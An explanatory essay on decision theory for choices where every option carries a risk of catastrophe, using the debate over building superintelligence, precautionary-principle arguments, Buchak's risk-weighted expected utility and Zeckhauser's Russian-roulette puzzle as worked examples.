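# Choosing when every option carries a known chance of catastrophe

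## What does it mean to choose when every option is risky?

Some decisions offer no safe option. A patient with a failing heart can refuse a dangerous operation, but the disease may kill her anyway. A family on the top floor of a burning house can jump or wait for a ladder that may not come. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, handles such cases with the same tools as any other gamble. Unlike most gambles, however, these are impossible to avoid, because refusing to act is also a choice that could end in disaster.

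People disagree about whether building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking) is one of these decisions, and each side has its favourite comparison. Those who want to stop or slow down often compare it to Russian roulette. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who accuses governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought the usual comparison was too mild and imagined a gun with a live round in almost every chamber.

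In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is best compared to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Without a bypass, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. Surgery exposes her to a much larger risk all at once, but if she survives, she gains many years in better health.

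The two comparisons can involve the same probability of death and still lead to opposite choices. In an invented pair of cases, a revolver with one round in six chambers and an operation each carry a one-in-six chance of death. The player is healthy and has forty years left if he declines. If he plays, he can expect an average of about 33 years, plus any prize. The patient has one year left if she declines and fifteen if the operation succeeds, so surgery gives her an average of 12.5 years. The cases differ in their baseline, meaning what happens to someone who declines.

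Most of the disagreement over the two pictures is about that baseline. Hunt and Yampolskiy write that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence", which is true only if waiting does little harm. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes as the harm of waiting, and adds the danger that war or some other technology will wreck civilisation in the meantime. The two sides also disagree about how likely superintelligence is to end in catastrophe. Hunt and Yampolskiy believe that no method for controlling a superintelligence can exist even in principle, so they would probably oppose building one even if they accepted Bostrom's account of the harm of waiting. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about Bostrom's paper, points out that Bostrom still thinks extinction is a serious possibility and bases his case on the size of the gains.

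### The basic terms

An option is anything the decision-maker can do, including doing nothing. An outcome is one of the ways things may turn out after the decision-maker takes an option. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad and so hard to reverse that it ends or permanently cripples what the decision-maker cares about, which rules out a second attempt. For the patient, that is death. For humanity, it includes extinction, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, counts two further cases: a collapse that leaves people as foragers for ever, and an inescapable global tyranny.

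A chance is a probability fixed by how the world works, as with dice or the cylinder of a revolver, while a credence is a person's degree of belief. A surgeon's record over a thousand similar operations gives the patient something close to a chance. Ord suggests in the same interview that estimating a risk of about one percent may take a thousand trials with at least ten bad results among them. There are no such trials for human extinction, so people who give a probability for it are reporting credences. Ord calls these "evidential probabilities", which are based on the best available evidence plus some inductive reasoning. When two experts give 5% and 50% for the same disaster, they may only have interpreted the same limited evidence differently.

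Background risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains whichever option the decision-maker takes. For the heart patient, it includes the chance of dying in a traffic accident, which the operation does not change. Her heart disease is not background risk, because surgery would cure it, so the danger from the disease counts only against refusing surgery. Background risk also depends on who is choosing. The danger from rivals' reckless AI projects is background risk for a single company that has no power over those rivals, but not for humanity as a whole, which could in principle prevent such projects.

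Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. The 12.5 years above came from this kind of sum, with years of life standing in for value. Years are often a poor stand-in, though. Bostrom gives the example of a coin that doubles a person's remaining lifespan on heads and kills on tails. For someone with forty years left, the average is forty either way, and a bonus year on heads tips it to 40.5 in favour of flipping. Hardly anyone would flip. This need not be a mistake: if the second forty years matter less to a person than the first forty, the coin has a lower expected *utility* than leaving it alone, even though it has a higher expected number of years. (Some theorists think that this repair doesn't go far enough and would change the rule itself.)

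Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An operation that succeeds four times in five has odds of 4:1. Differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% are easier to see in odds than in percentages. Raising the probability of success from 50% to 55% raises the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while raising it from 90% to 95% raises them from 9:1 to 19:1, because the second change halves the probability of failure.

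### State risk and step risk

The two dangers in the surgery comparison behave differently over time. The disease is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen in. The operation is a step risk, which a person takes once, in moving from one situation to another. Other writers call this a "transition risk". According to the entry, the distinction appears to go back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

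Small state risks add up over time. If a situation carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the probability of getting through a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. Now suppose there is a way out that carries a one-off 20% risk of catastrophe and, if it works, ends the yearly danger for good. Taking it raises the probability of getting through the century from about 37% to 80%. The step is therefore safer than staying put, although it looks far more frightening because its risk is 20 times that of a single year of waiting.

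The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk and on how long the wait would last. The table below shows the accumulated risk at three yearly rates, and how long it takes for waiting to become as dangerous as a single step with a 20% chance of catastrophe.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Time to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | about 223 years |
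| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | about 22 years |
| 2.5% | 22.4% | 71.8% | 92.0% | about 9 years |

If waiting carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, taking the step with a 20% chance is riskier than waiting over the next century. At 1% a year, the step is riskier than waiting if the danger will pass by itself within two decades.

The case for the step also depends on how much of the danger it removes. If success only halves the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the probability of surviving the century is 0.8 × 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 48%, which is still better than the 37% chance without the step. If success leaves the yearly risk unchanged, the probability drops to 29%, which is worse than not taking the step. So anyone who argues for a dangerous step because the present is dangerous needs to explain which present dangers it would reduce, and by how much.

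Treating an uncertain yearly chance as a known one can overstate the long-term risk. The 63% figure is based on a known 1% chance each year. If someone instead has a 1% credence because they think the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the first-year risk is still 1%. But the risk over a century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%, because there is a 50% chance that there was never any danger to accumulate. The 20% step is still less risky, but by a much smaller margin.

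State risks give a reason to hurry, other things equal. Step risks give no general reason to hurry or delay, because the danger depends on how well people have prepared when they take the step. According to the forum entry, AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That seems right for the launch of a superintelligence, but AI can also carry a state risk. If weaker systems help people make biological weapons, the risk of catastrophe grows the longer that situation lasts, whether or not anyone ever builds a stronger system.

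It is easy to leave out the state risk, even in formal work. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe that a growing literature weighs the benefits of new technology against the risk of extinction in models where stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, standing still is also dangerous. Further development can then lower the total risk by bringing technical remedies sooner and by making societies rich enough to be willing to pay for safety. Models in which stagnation is safe assume, before any evidence is considered, that the choice is like Russian roulette, where not playing carries no risk.

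### Whose baseline?

Bostrom starts with a deliberately simple comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left, which corresponds to a 2.5% yearly risk of death (the bottom row of the table). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%.

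The cut-off depends largely on the figure of 1,400 years. If success brought 60 years instead, the same sum would give a cut-off of one third. The cut-off also depends on whose losses Bostrom counts. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. Nearly all of them will die within a century if nothing changes, so for them the baseline is fatal. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, his 2014 book also made the point that counting only present people favours speed.

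Individuals die but the species goes on, so for someone who cares mainly about the long future, the baseline is the yearly risk of extinction or irreversible collapse. The natural part of that risk must be far below 2.5%, since humanity has lasted some two hundred thousand years. The part that people have added, through nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, is much harder to estimate, and Ord thinks it now exceeds the natural part. If the total is nearer to 0.1% a year than to 1%, the top row of the table applies and a patient planner has plenty of time. Bostrom doesn't dispute this. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set the extinction-minimising view aside for future work and that an all-things-considered answer would need it.

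So the surgery comparison fits the prospects of people now alive much better than those of the species. It also leaves out some options. "Declining" may mean never building superintelligence, building it later, or building narrower systems that could supply some of the medical benefits at less risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Bostrom himself soon moves from whether to launch to when, and he does not claim that his calculations amount to policy advice.

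Neither analogy helps much with the question of consent. The roulette player and the heart patient each choose the risk for themselves, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone. A surgeon may not operate on people who have refused, so Russell's complaint about private companies still applies even if Bostrom is right about the illness.

### Three questions

A chooser who has settled the baseline still has to decide which rule to use. Expected utility lets a large enough gain outweigh a large probability of ruin, and many people think a chooser may, or must, give the worst outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

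The probability of catastrophe may be fixed, or it may depend on who acts. Once a player pulls the trigger in Russian roulette, being careful doesn't change the chance of death. In surgery, the risk depends on the surgeon too, so a patient who hears that one operation in five ends in death should ask which surgeons performed those operations.

When several parties choose at once, one party's refusal does not provide the safety that a lone chooser's would, because the others may go ahead. Bove reports that Russell believes the head of each main AI company wants to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the person in charge.

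Competition to build advanced AI raises all three questions at once. Developers must weigh an enormous gain against extinction, their skill and care affect the probability of failure, and each decides while its rivals are deciding too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, identifies two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that neither is meaningfully regulated.

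## Which decision rule should be used when every option can end in disaster?

People who agree about the baseline, the stakes and the probabilities can still disagree about what to do because they use different decision rules. Suppose, for example, that a decision-maker must choose one of three options, each with a known chance of catastrophe, which has a utility of 0. Option A has a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a utility of 50. Option B has a 12% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a utility of 60. Option C has a 30% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a utility of 90. Any of the three could be "doing nothing".

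| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 45 | 52.8 | 63 | C |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | 10% | 12% | 30% | A |
| Maximin (best worst outcome) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no answer |
| Highest risk-weighted expected utility, with *p* squared | 40.5 | 46.5 | 44.1 | B |

### Expected utility

Expected utility favours C because the extra value of its good outcome outweighs the extra danger. The classic argument for the rule is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. One of those conditions, continuity, means roughly that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble that risks it, however small its probability and however good the other possible outcomes. Another, independence, means that a person who prefers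 one gamble to another should still prefer it if both become part of a larger gamble in the same way.

Another argument favors the option with the higher average payoff, even if it is riskier, when a choice is repeated many times. It doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because they end the series. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin toss that pays ten dollars or nothing with one that pays four dollars either way. On a single toss, a cautious person might reasonably take the four dollars. Over a long series, nearly everybody should prefer the riskier coin, because it will almost certainly average about five dollars a toss.

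The main worry about expected utility is that a big enough prize can justify almost any danger. Suppose option D had a 99% chance of catastrophe and a good outcome worth 6,400. Its expected utility would be 64, so the rule would pick it over C. A defender can reply that nothing is worth 6,400 on a scale where A's good outcome is worth 50. If utility had an upper limit of 100, a 1% chance of success could never contribute more than 1. This reply works for D, but the choice then depends on the upper limit, which people have no agreed way to determine.

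### Looking only at the disaster

Someone who thinks catastrophe is different in kind from other losses might choose A, the option with the lowest chance of it. Bostrom proposed a similar rule of thumb in 2002, called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rationale is that people can recover from other losses and try again.

The problem is that the rule doesn't limit how much value to give up for safety. If A's good outcome were worth 1 instead of 50, the rule would still require choosing A over B, which gives up 59 units of value in the likely case to lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points.

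Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, regardless of how likely they are. That makes it usable when nobody knows the probabilities, and it appeals to people who want a guarantee rather than a good average. None of the three options here offers a guarantee, and all have the same worst outcome, so maximin doesn't rank them. Comparing the second-worst outcomes is a natural way to break the tie, but it picks C, the option most likely to end in catastrophe. Maximin would also pick C if a catastrophe under C left something worth 0.01.

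Buchak objects to maximin on more general grounds. She thinks reasonable people care both about keeping the bad scenarios from being too bad ("prudence") and about making the good ones very good ("venturesomeness"), but maximin gives no weight to venturesomeness.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own rule is a compromise between these two aims. The decision-maker ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. The worst outcome counts in full, because she is certain to do at least that well. She treats each better outcome as an improvement on the one below it. The size of the improvement is the gap in utility between the two outcomes, and its probability is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one.

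Multiplying each size by its probability and adding the results gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak first puts the probability through a risk function *r*, which starts at *r*(0) = 0, ends at *r*(1) = 1 and never falls in between:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and *P*₂ the probability of getting the second outcome or a better one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, and a 1% chance as 0.01%.

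Buchak illustrates the rule with a job at a start-up. The firm may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). So the applicant is sure of 1 and has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. The ordinary expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01. Weighting each gain by the square of its probability *p* lowers the total to about 3.10. A bolder person who uses the square root of *p* would get about 4.88.

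The A, B, C example has only one improvement, from catastrophe to the good outcome, so A scores 0.9² × 50 = 40.5, B scores 0.88² × 60 = 46.5 and C scores 0.7² × 90 = 44.1. B overtakes C because squaring cuts C's 70% chance of success to 49%, but B's 88% only to 77%.

Buchak claims that two people can agree on all the utilities and probabilities and still reasonably disagree about how much the worse scenarios should count. Their disagreement shows up most in one-off choices where the worst outcome is far below the rest. This is different from saying that the second forty years of life matter less than the first, which is a claim about utility. The utilities of 50, 60 and 90 already include any such difference.

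If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, a higher *k* means more caution. The rule picks C when *k* is below about 1.8, B when *k* is between 1.8 and 8.1, and A above that. Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that reasonable caution stops near the point of caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2.5. Choosing A requires putting more than 99% of the weight on the worse half. So on Buchak's view, a reasonable person could choose B or C, but choosing A would be overcautious.

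Risk weighting makes a reckless choice like option D much harder to justify, but does not rule it out. With *p* squared, D scores only 0.64, but it would beat B if its prize rose above about 465,000.

The more distinctive drawback of risk-weighted expected utility is that it violates independence, so a person may want to change her plan for no good reason. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she faces the choice at all. On heads she gets 100, and on tails she must choose between B and C. Before the toss, the plan "take B on tails" has a risk-weighted expected utility of 63.0 and the plan "take C on tails" has 67.5, so she plans to take C. If the coin lands tails, she prefers B, even though she has learned nothing new about either option. An expected utility maximiser would choose C both before and after the toss.

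The decision-maker can avoid this problem by following Buchak's advice to evaluate whole paths of choices rather than each choice separately, which means committing to C and sticking with it. But then she has to take an option that her own rule ranks second when she considers only what is still ahead. This is not clearly worse than letting a 1% chance of a huge prize outweigh a 99% chance of catastrophe, but it does mean that risk weighting has drawbacks even when everyone knows the probabilities.

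### Does precaution forbid everything?

Governments worried about catastrophe appeal to the precautionary principle more often than to any of these formulas. The principle is a family of rules that call for measures against a possible catastrophe before anyone has established how likely it is. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates weak versions from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to this, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He attacks the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

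He objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, including inaction. A ban on nuclear power prevents accidents but may lead a country to burn more coal. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs but delay drugs that would have saved others. A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water was expected to save between about five and 112 lives a year, at a cost of more than 200 million dollars. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would force some local water companies to close, leaving their customers to use private wells with even more arsenic.

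Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the others. They notice losses more than forgone gains, for example, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and new technology is not.

His charge applies fully to A, B and C. All three carry a serious risk of catastrophe, so the strong principle rules them all out. Knowing the exact probabilities doesn't help, because the principle depends on whether an option carries such a risk, not on how the risks compare. Defenders of precaution have tried to avoid this result by narrowing the principle.

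The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits the precautionary principle to cases where maximin makes sense, using conditions from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives must have outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. This restriction avoids paralysis only by making the principle inapplicable to the example, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, cares a great deal about the difference between 50 and 90, and has no option that secures an acceptable minimum. Buchak argues that the restriction makes maximin useless for most policy, since policies usually differ a lot in the non-disastrous cases too. Using maximin without the restriction would mean ignoring those differences.

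Daniel Steel, another philosopher, relies on proportionality in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). A version of the principle may justify a precaution only if the same version does not also rule it out, and people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. In the example, a version that rejects any option with more than a 20% chance of catastrophe excludes C and leaves A and B, and B is preferred because it is less costly. With a cut-off of 11%, only A remains. With a cut-off of 5%, no option remains, so Steel's test rejects that version. Proportionality therefore answers Sunstein's objection, but the choice between A and B depends on the cut-off. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, most of which Sunstein finds sensible, similarly call for comparing the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.

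In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the precautionary principle only to ruin, meaning irreversible and system-wide loss such as human extinction. They reject cost-benefit analysis in these cases because, they argue, ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite and no finite gain can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. For dangers that stay local, they accept ordinary risk management. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they believe could do harm worldwide, but they regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

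This answers Sunstein only if at least one option carries no risk of ruin. If they all carry some, they all have an infinite expected loss, so A looks no better than C. The advice to avoid any action that can lead to ruin doesn't help either, because it rules out every option.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that someone who keeps taking small risks of ruin is virtually certain to be ruined eventually. This argument works for state risks and for habits of risk-taking, but it is much weaker against a single step risk. Ruin is also not inevitable if the danger shrinks quickly enough. For example, a 1% risk that halves every year adds up to less than 2% over all future time.

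### Is precaution incoherent?

Sunstein's argument concerns what the principle recommends. Martin Peterson, a philosopher of risk, made a more formal case in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He tried to show that even a very modest version conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of Peterson's stronger theorem:

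- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the safer act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
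- Dominance: people should not prefer an act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- Total order: people can rank all acts, and their rankings do not go round in circles.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble whose outcomes are 10, 5, −5 and −10, each with a probability of 25%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 10 to 5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 exactly makes up for that. The average is zero before and after. But if the −10 outcome is fatal, the changed gamble also has a ten-point lower chance of death, so anyone who follows the precautionary premise has to strictly prefer it. This contradicts the judgment that the two gambles are equally good.

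Boyer-Kassem, also a philosopher, accepts that the premises conflict but denies that this discredits precaution. He objects, among other things, that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome, whereas many writers think the principle matters most when they can't, as when nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. This objection doesn't apply to A, B and C, where the list of outcomes is complete.

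Boyer-Kassem also points out that Peterson's precautionary premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a team is sent to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan has a single fatal scenario with a probability of 20%, while the other has eight different fatal scenarios with a probability of 5% each. No sensible supporter of precaution would prefer the second plan, since the team is twice as likely to die under it, but Peterson's premise favours it because 5% is less than 20%.

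His third objection is more fundamental. Believers in precaution separate fatal outcomes from the rest because they hold that ordinary benefits cannot make up for them. The Archimedean condition assumes the opposite, so the conflict is unsurprising, and believers in precaution should reject the condition.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers much of this with a more general theorem. He does not assume dominance or total order, and he allows that people may be unable to compare some outcomes or likelihoods. His version of precaution counts together all the scenarios in which an act leads to its fatal outcome, so the repair team is no longer a counterexample. He replaces the Archimedean condition with the assumption that there is at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including a fatal one, where one option is sufficiently more likely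 to be fatal but is still an acceptable choice. Any such pair contradicts the precautionary premise.

Defenders of precaution can consistently hold it as a general rule only if they never accept a significant increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for something else. In the example, anyone who thinks a two-point increase is significant but would still allow B instead of A has given up that rule.

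Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers two ways the principle could allow small trade-offs and finds a problem with each. One is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the principle ignores differences of up to two points and judges such pairs by their ordinary benefits. Then B beats A. Now insert eight more options between B and C, each two points more dangerous than the one before and a little more valuable. Each beats the one before it, and C beats the last of them. Yet A beats C, because a gap of 20 points is too large to ignore, so the rankings form a cycle.

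Alternatively, the principle might ignore any chance of catastrophe below a threshold. This doesn't produce circles, but the answer depends on how people divide up their decisions. With a threshold of 1%, a regulator could approve twenty chemicals one at a time, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they carry a chance of about 9.5%, so she would reject them as a package. To apply the rule safely, she would have to evaluate every chemical she will ever consider at once, which nobody can do.

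### Putting catastrophe first

In *Modeling the Precautionary Principle with Lexical Utilities* (2021), Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches accept the drawbacks of consistency and rank avoiding catastrophe above all other goods, as a dictionary puts every word beginning with *a* before any word beginning with *b*. In the simplest form of their model, each outcome gets two utilities. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second measures ordinary gains and losses. The decision-maker compares the options by the first expected utility, which is the negative of the probability of catastrophe, and uses the second only to break ties.

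The lexical rule picks A because its first value, −0.10, is higher than B's −0.12 and C's −0.30. Unlike maximin and the strong precautionary principle, the rule always gives an answer when someone can supply the numbers. It also satisfies every condition behind expected utility except continuity.

Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* argues that anyone who uses such a model has to accept one of three unwelcome results. If the line between catastrophe and ordinary harm is sharp, a trivial difference can have enormous consequences. In his example, a government deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, but is willing to risk 999 for a large enough economic gain. Then an expert whom nobody trusts predicts 1,000. If there is any chance that he's right, no economic gain can justify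 leaving the economy open.

If the line is vague, and one extra patient never turns an acceptable number into a catastrophe, the government's choices can form a cycle. It could accept a series of policies, each with one more patient and a bit more money than the last, until the number is plainly catastrophic. Under the rule, it would then have to return to the first policy. The government could avoid the cycle by treating neither of two neighbouring policies in the vague region as permissible, but if those were its only options, it would have no permissible choice.

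Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that a world with people differs in kind from one without, but argues that the same problem then arises with the probability of extinction. In 2008 a few critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, even though it could not be absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. If cancelling the experiment carried even a slightly lower risk of extinction, the lexical rule would have required CERN to cancel it, whatever the benefits of running it. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't solve the problem, since one more dissenting professor might push the estimate just above it. If the threshold is vague, the rule again leads to cycles and paralysis.

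This argument is just as strong when every option carries risk. Suppose B's chance of catastrophe falls from 12% to 10.001%, and its good outcome is worth a million instead of 60. The lexical rule still selects A. Two options rarely carry exactly the same chance of catastrophe, so the tie-breaker will seldom apply. In practice, the rule comes very close to minimising the chance of catastrophe and ignoring everything else.

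Bartha and DesRoches offer a more practical defence, which Stefánsson takes seriously. In many real decisions people cannot put precise numbers on the probabilities or the stakes, and a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may lead to better results than a calculation with made-up figures. Perhaps also no available benefit is large enough to justify the danger, even if some imaginable benefit would be. The first point does not apply when the chances are known. The second may hold for particular choices, but anyone relying on it would have to show that it does.

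### Buchak's replacement for the precautionary principle

Buchak proposes risk weighting to keep the appeal of precaution without a special category of harm. The ethical part of her argument is that when people choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. Nobody can ask future people how much risk they would accept, so a decision that mainly affects them should be very cautious.

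In her climate example, an "industrious" policy gives future people a 5% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of one worth 500. A "precautionary" policy gives them a 1% chance of the same disaster and a 99% chance of an outcome worth 0. The expected utilities are −25 and −100, so the industrious policy ranks higher. With *r*(*p*) = *p*²·⁵, the values are about −764 and −248, so the precautionary policy ranks higher.

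Unlike the precautionary principle, this approach has no threshold at which a small change in the evidence reverses the policy. It also counts the drawbacks of precautions, which can outweigh the danger if they are large enough. The same weighting gives 38.4 for A, 43.6 for B and 36.9 for C, so someone choosing for others should take B, even with nearly the greatest caution that Buchak considers reasonable.

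The implications of Buchak's principle are less clear when the people who stand to gain are not the ones who stand to lose. She leaves open the case of a policy that might be wonderful for present people, who are willing to gamble, and terrible for future ones. She also admits that the limits of reasonable caution need more work.

### What changes when the chances are unknown?

Most of these disagreements remain even when everyone knows the probabilities. Expected utility and risk weighting still give different answers, and people who would accept some extra risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit still disagree with those who would accept none. Sunstein's charge and Stefánsson's trilemma also still apply, because they depend on how a rule treats risk, not on where the probabilities come from.

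According to Stefánsson, most people would agree to maximise some kind of expected value, possibly a risk-weighted one, if the probabilities were well founded. Steel applies the precautionary principle even to some known probabilities, and Taleb and colleagues apply it whenever ruin is possible. But when the chances are known, the case for A looks weak, because it requires either ignoring nearly everything except the worst outcome or refusing to trade any safety for any benefit. B and C are the stronger candidates, and the choice between them depends on whether people may give worse outcomes extra weight in a choice they can make only once.

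Other disputes arise only when people don't know the chances. If everyone knows them, nobody needs to decide who bears the burden of proof or how much evidence should trigger precautions. Maximin also loses most of its appeal when the chances are known.

Stewart discusses a two-stage rule that reverses the lexical order, putting trade-offs first and precaution second. The decision-maker starts with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows and keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. From those, she picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the range. If C's chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, while the chances for A and B stay fixed, C's expected utility lies between 36 and 63 and B's stays at 52.8. C is best at 30% and B is best at 60%, but A is never best, so it is eliminated. The rule then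 picks B, because 52.8 is higher than C's minimum of 36. With the original known chances, it would have picked C.

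## Does a high chance of disaster justify taking more risk?

People in great danger sometimes reason that they may as well gamble because they are probably doomed anyway. Whether this makes sense depends mostly on how the gamble would affect the danger they already face. A patient with a month to live can reasonably accept an operation that kills half of those who have it, if surviving it would cure her. Her illness gives her no extra reason to accept an equally dangerous operation on her knee, because she would probably die before she got much use out of the repaired knee.

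### Zeckhauser's revolver

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a test case that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in their 1979 paper on choice under risk. Someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but she can first pay to remove one bullet. Should she pay more to go from four bullets to three, or from one to none? People tend to value the second more because it makes them completely safe.

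If money is worthless to the dead, they have it the wrong way round. Let *V* be the value of her life if she survives without paying, let death count as zero, and let *L* be the largest share of *V* she would give up to remove a bullet. At that price, paying and not paying are equally good:

Four bullets to three: 3/6 × (1 − *L*) × *V* = 2/6 × *V*, so *L* = 1/3

One bullet to none: 6/6 × (1 − *L*) × *V* = 5/6 × *V*, so *L* = 1/6

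She feels the cost only if she lives. With three bullets left, she lives on three of the chambers and owes one of those three to the payment. With no bullets left, she lives on all six and owes only one of the six to the payment. In general, if a payment raises her probability of survival from *s* to *s* + *r*, she should be willing to give up a share *r*/(*s* + *r*) of the value of her life. (This is not the same as a share of her money. She might part with nearly all her savings before her life became a third less worth living.)

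So being in great danger is a reason to pay more for safety, but it doesn't follow that she should be more willing to add a bullet in return for a prize. With an empty gun, her life would have to become 20% better to make up for adding one bullet, because 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. With three bullets already in the gun, it would have to become 50% better.

| Bullets in the gun | Share of life's value worth giving up to remove one | Improvement needed to accept one more |
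|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | no improvement is enough |

Each new bullet fills an empty chamber, and each empty chamber matters more when she has fewer of them. So in this case, a high chance of dying is a reason for her to avoid adding another bullet.

### The dead-anyway effect

People at high risk will pay more for the same reduction in risk, because they are more likely to die before they could enjoy the money. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) named this general result the dead-anyway effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*.

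Economists often measure this with the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which a person would trade wealth for a small increase in the probability of survival. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, write it as

VSL = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*) *u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)]

Here *w* is wealth, *p* is the probability of death, *u* and *v* are the utilities of that wealth to someone alive and dead, and *u*′ and *v*′ are the utilities of one more dollar in each case. The numerator is the value of survival, and the denominator is the average value of a dollar. If a dollar is worth more to the living than to the dead, raising *p* lowers the denominator, so the fraction rises.

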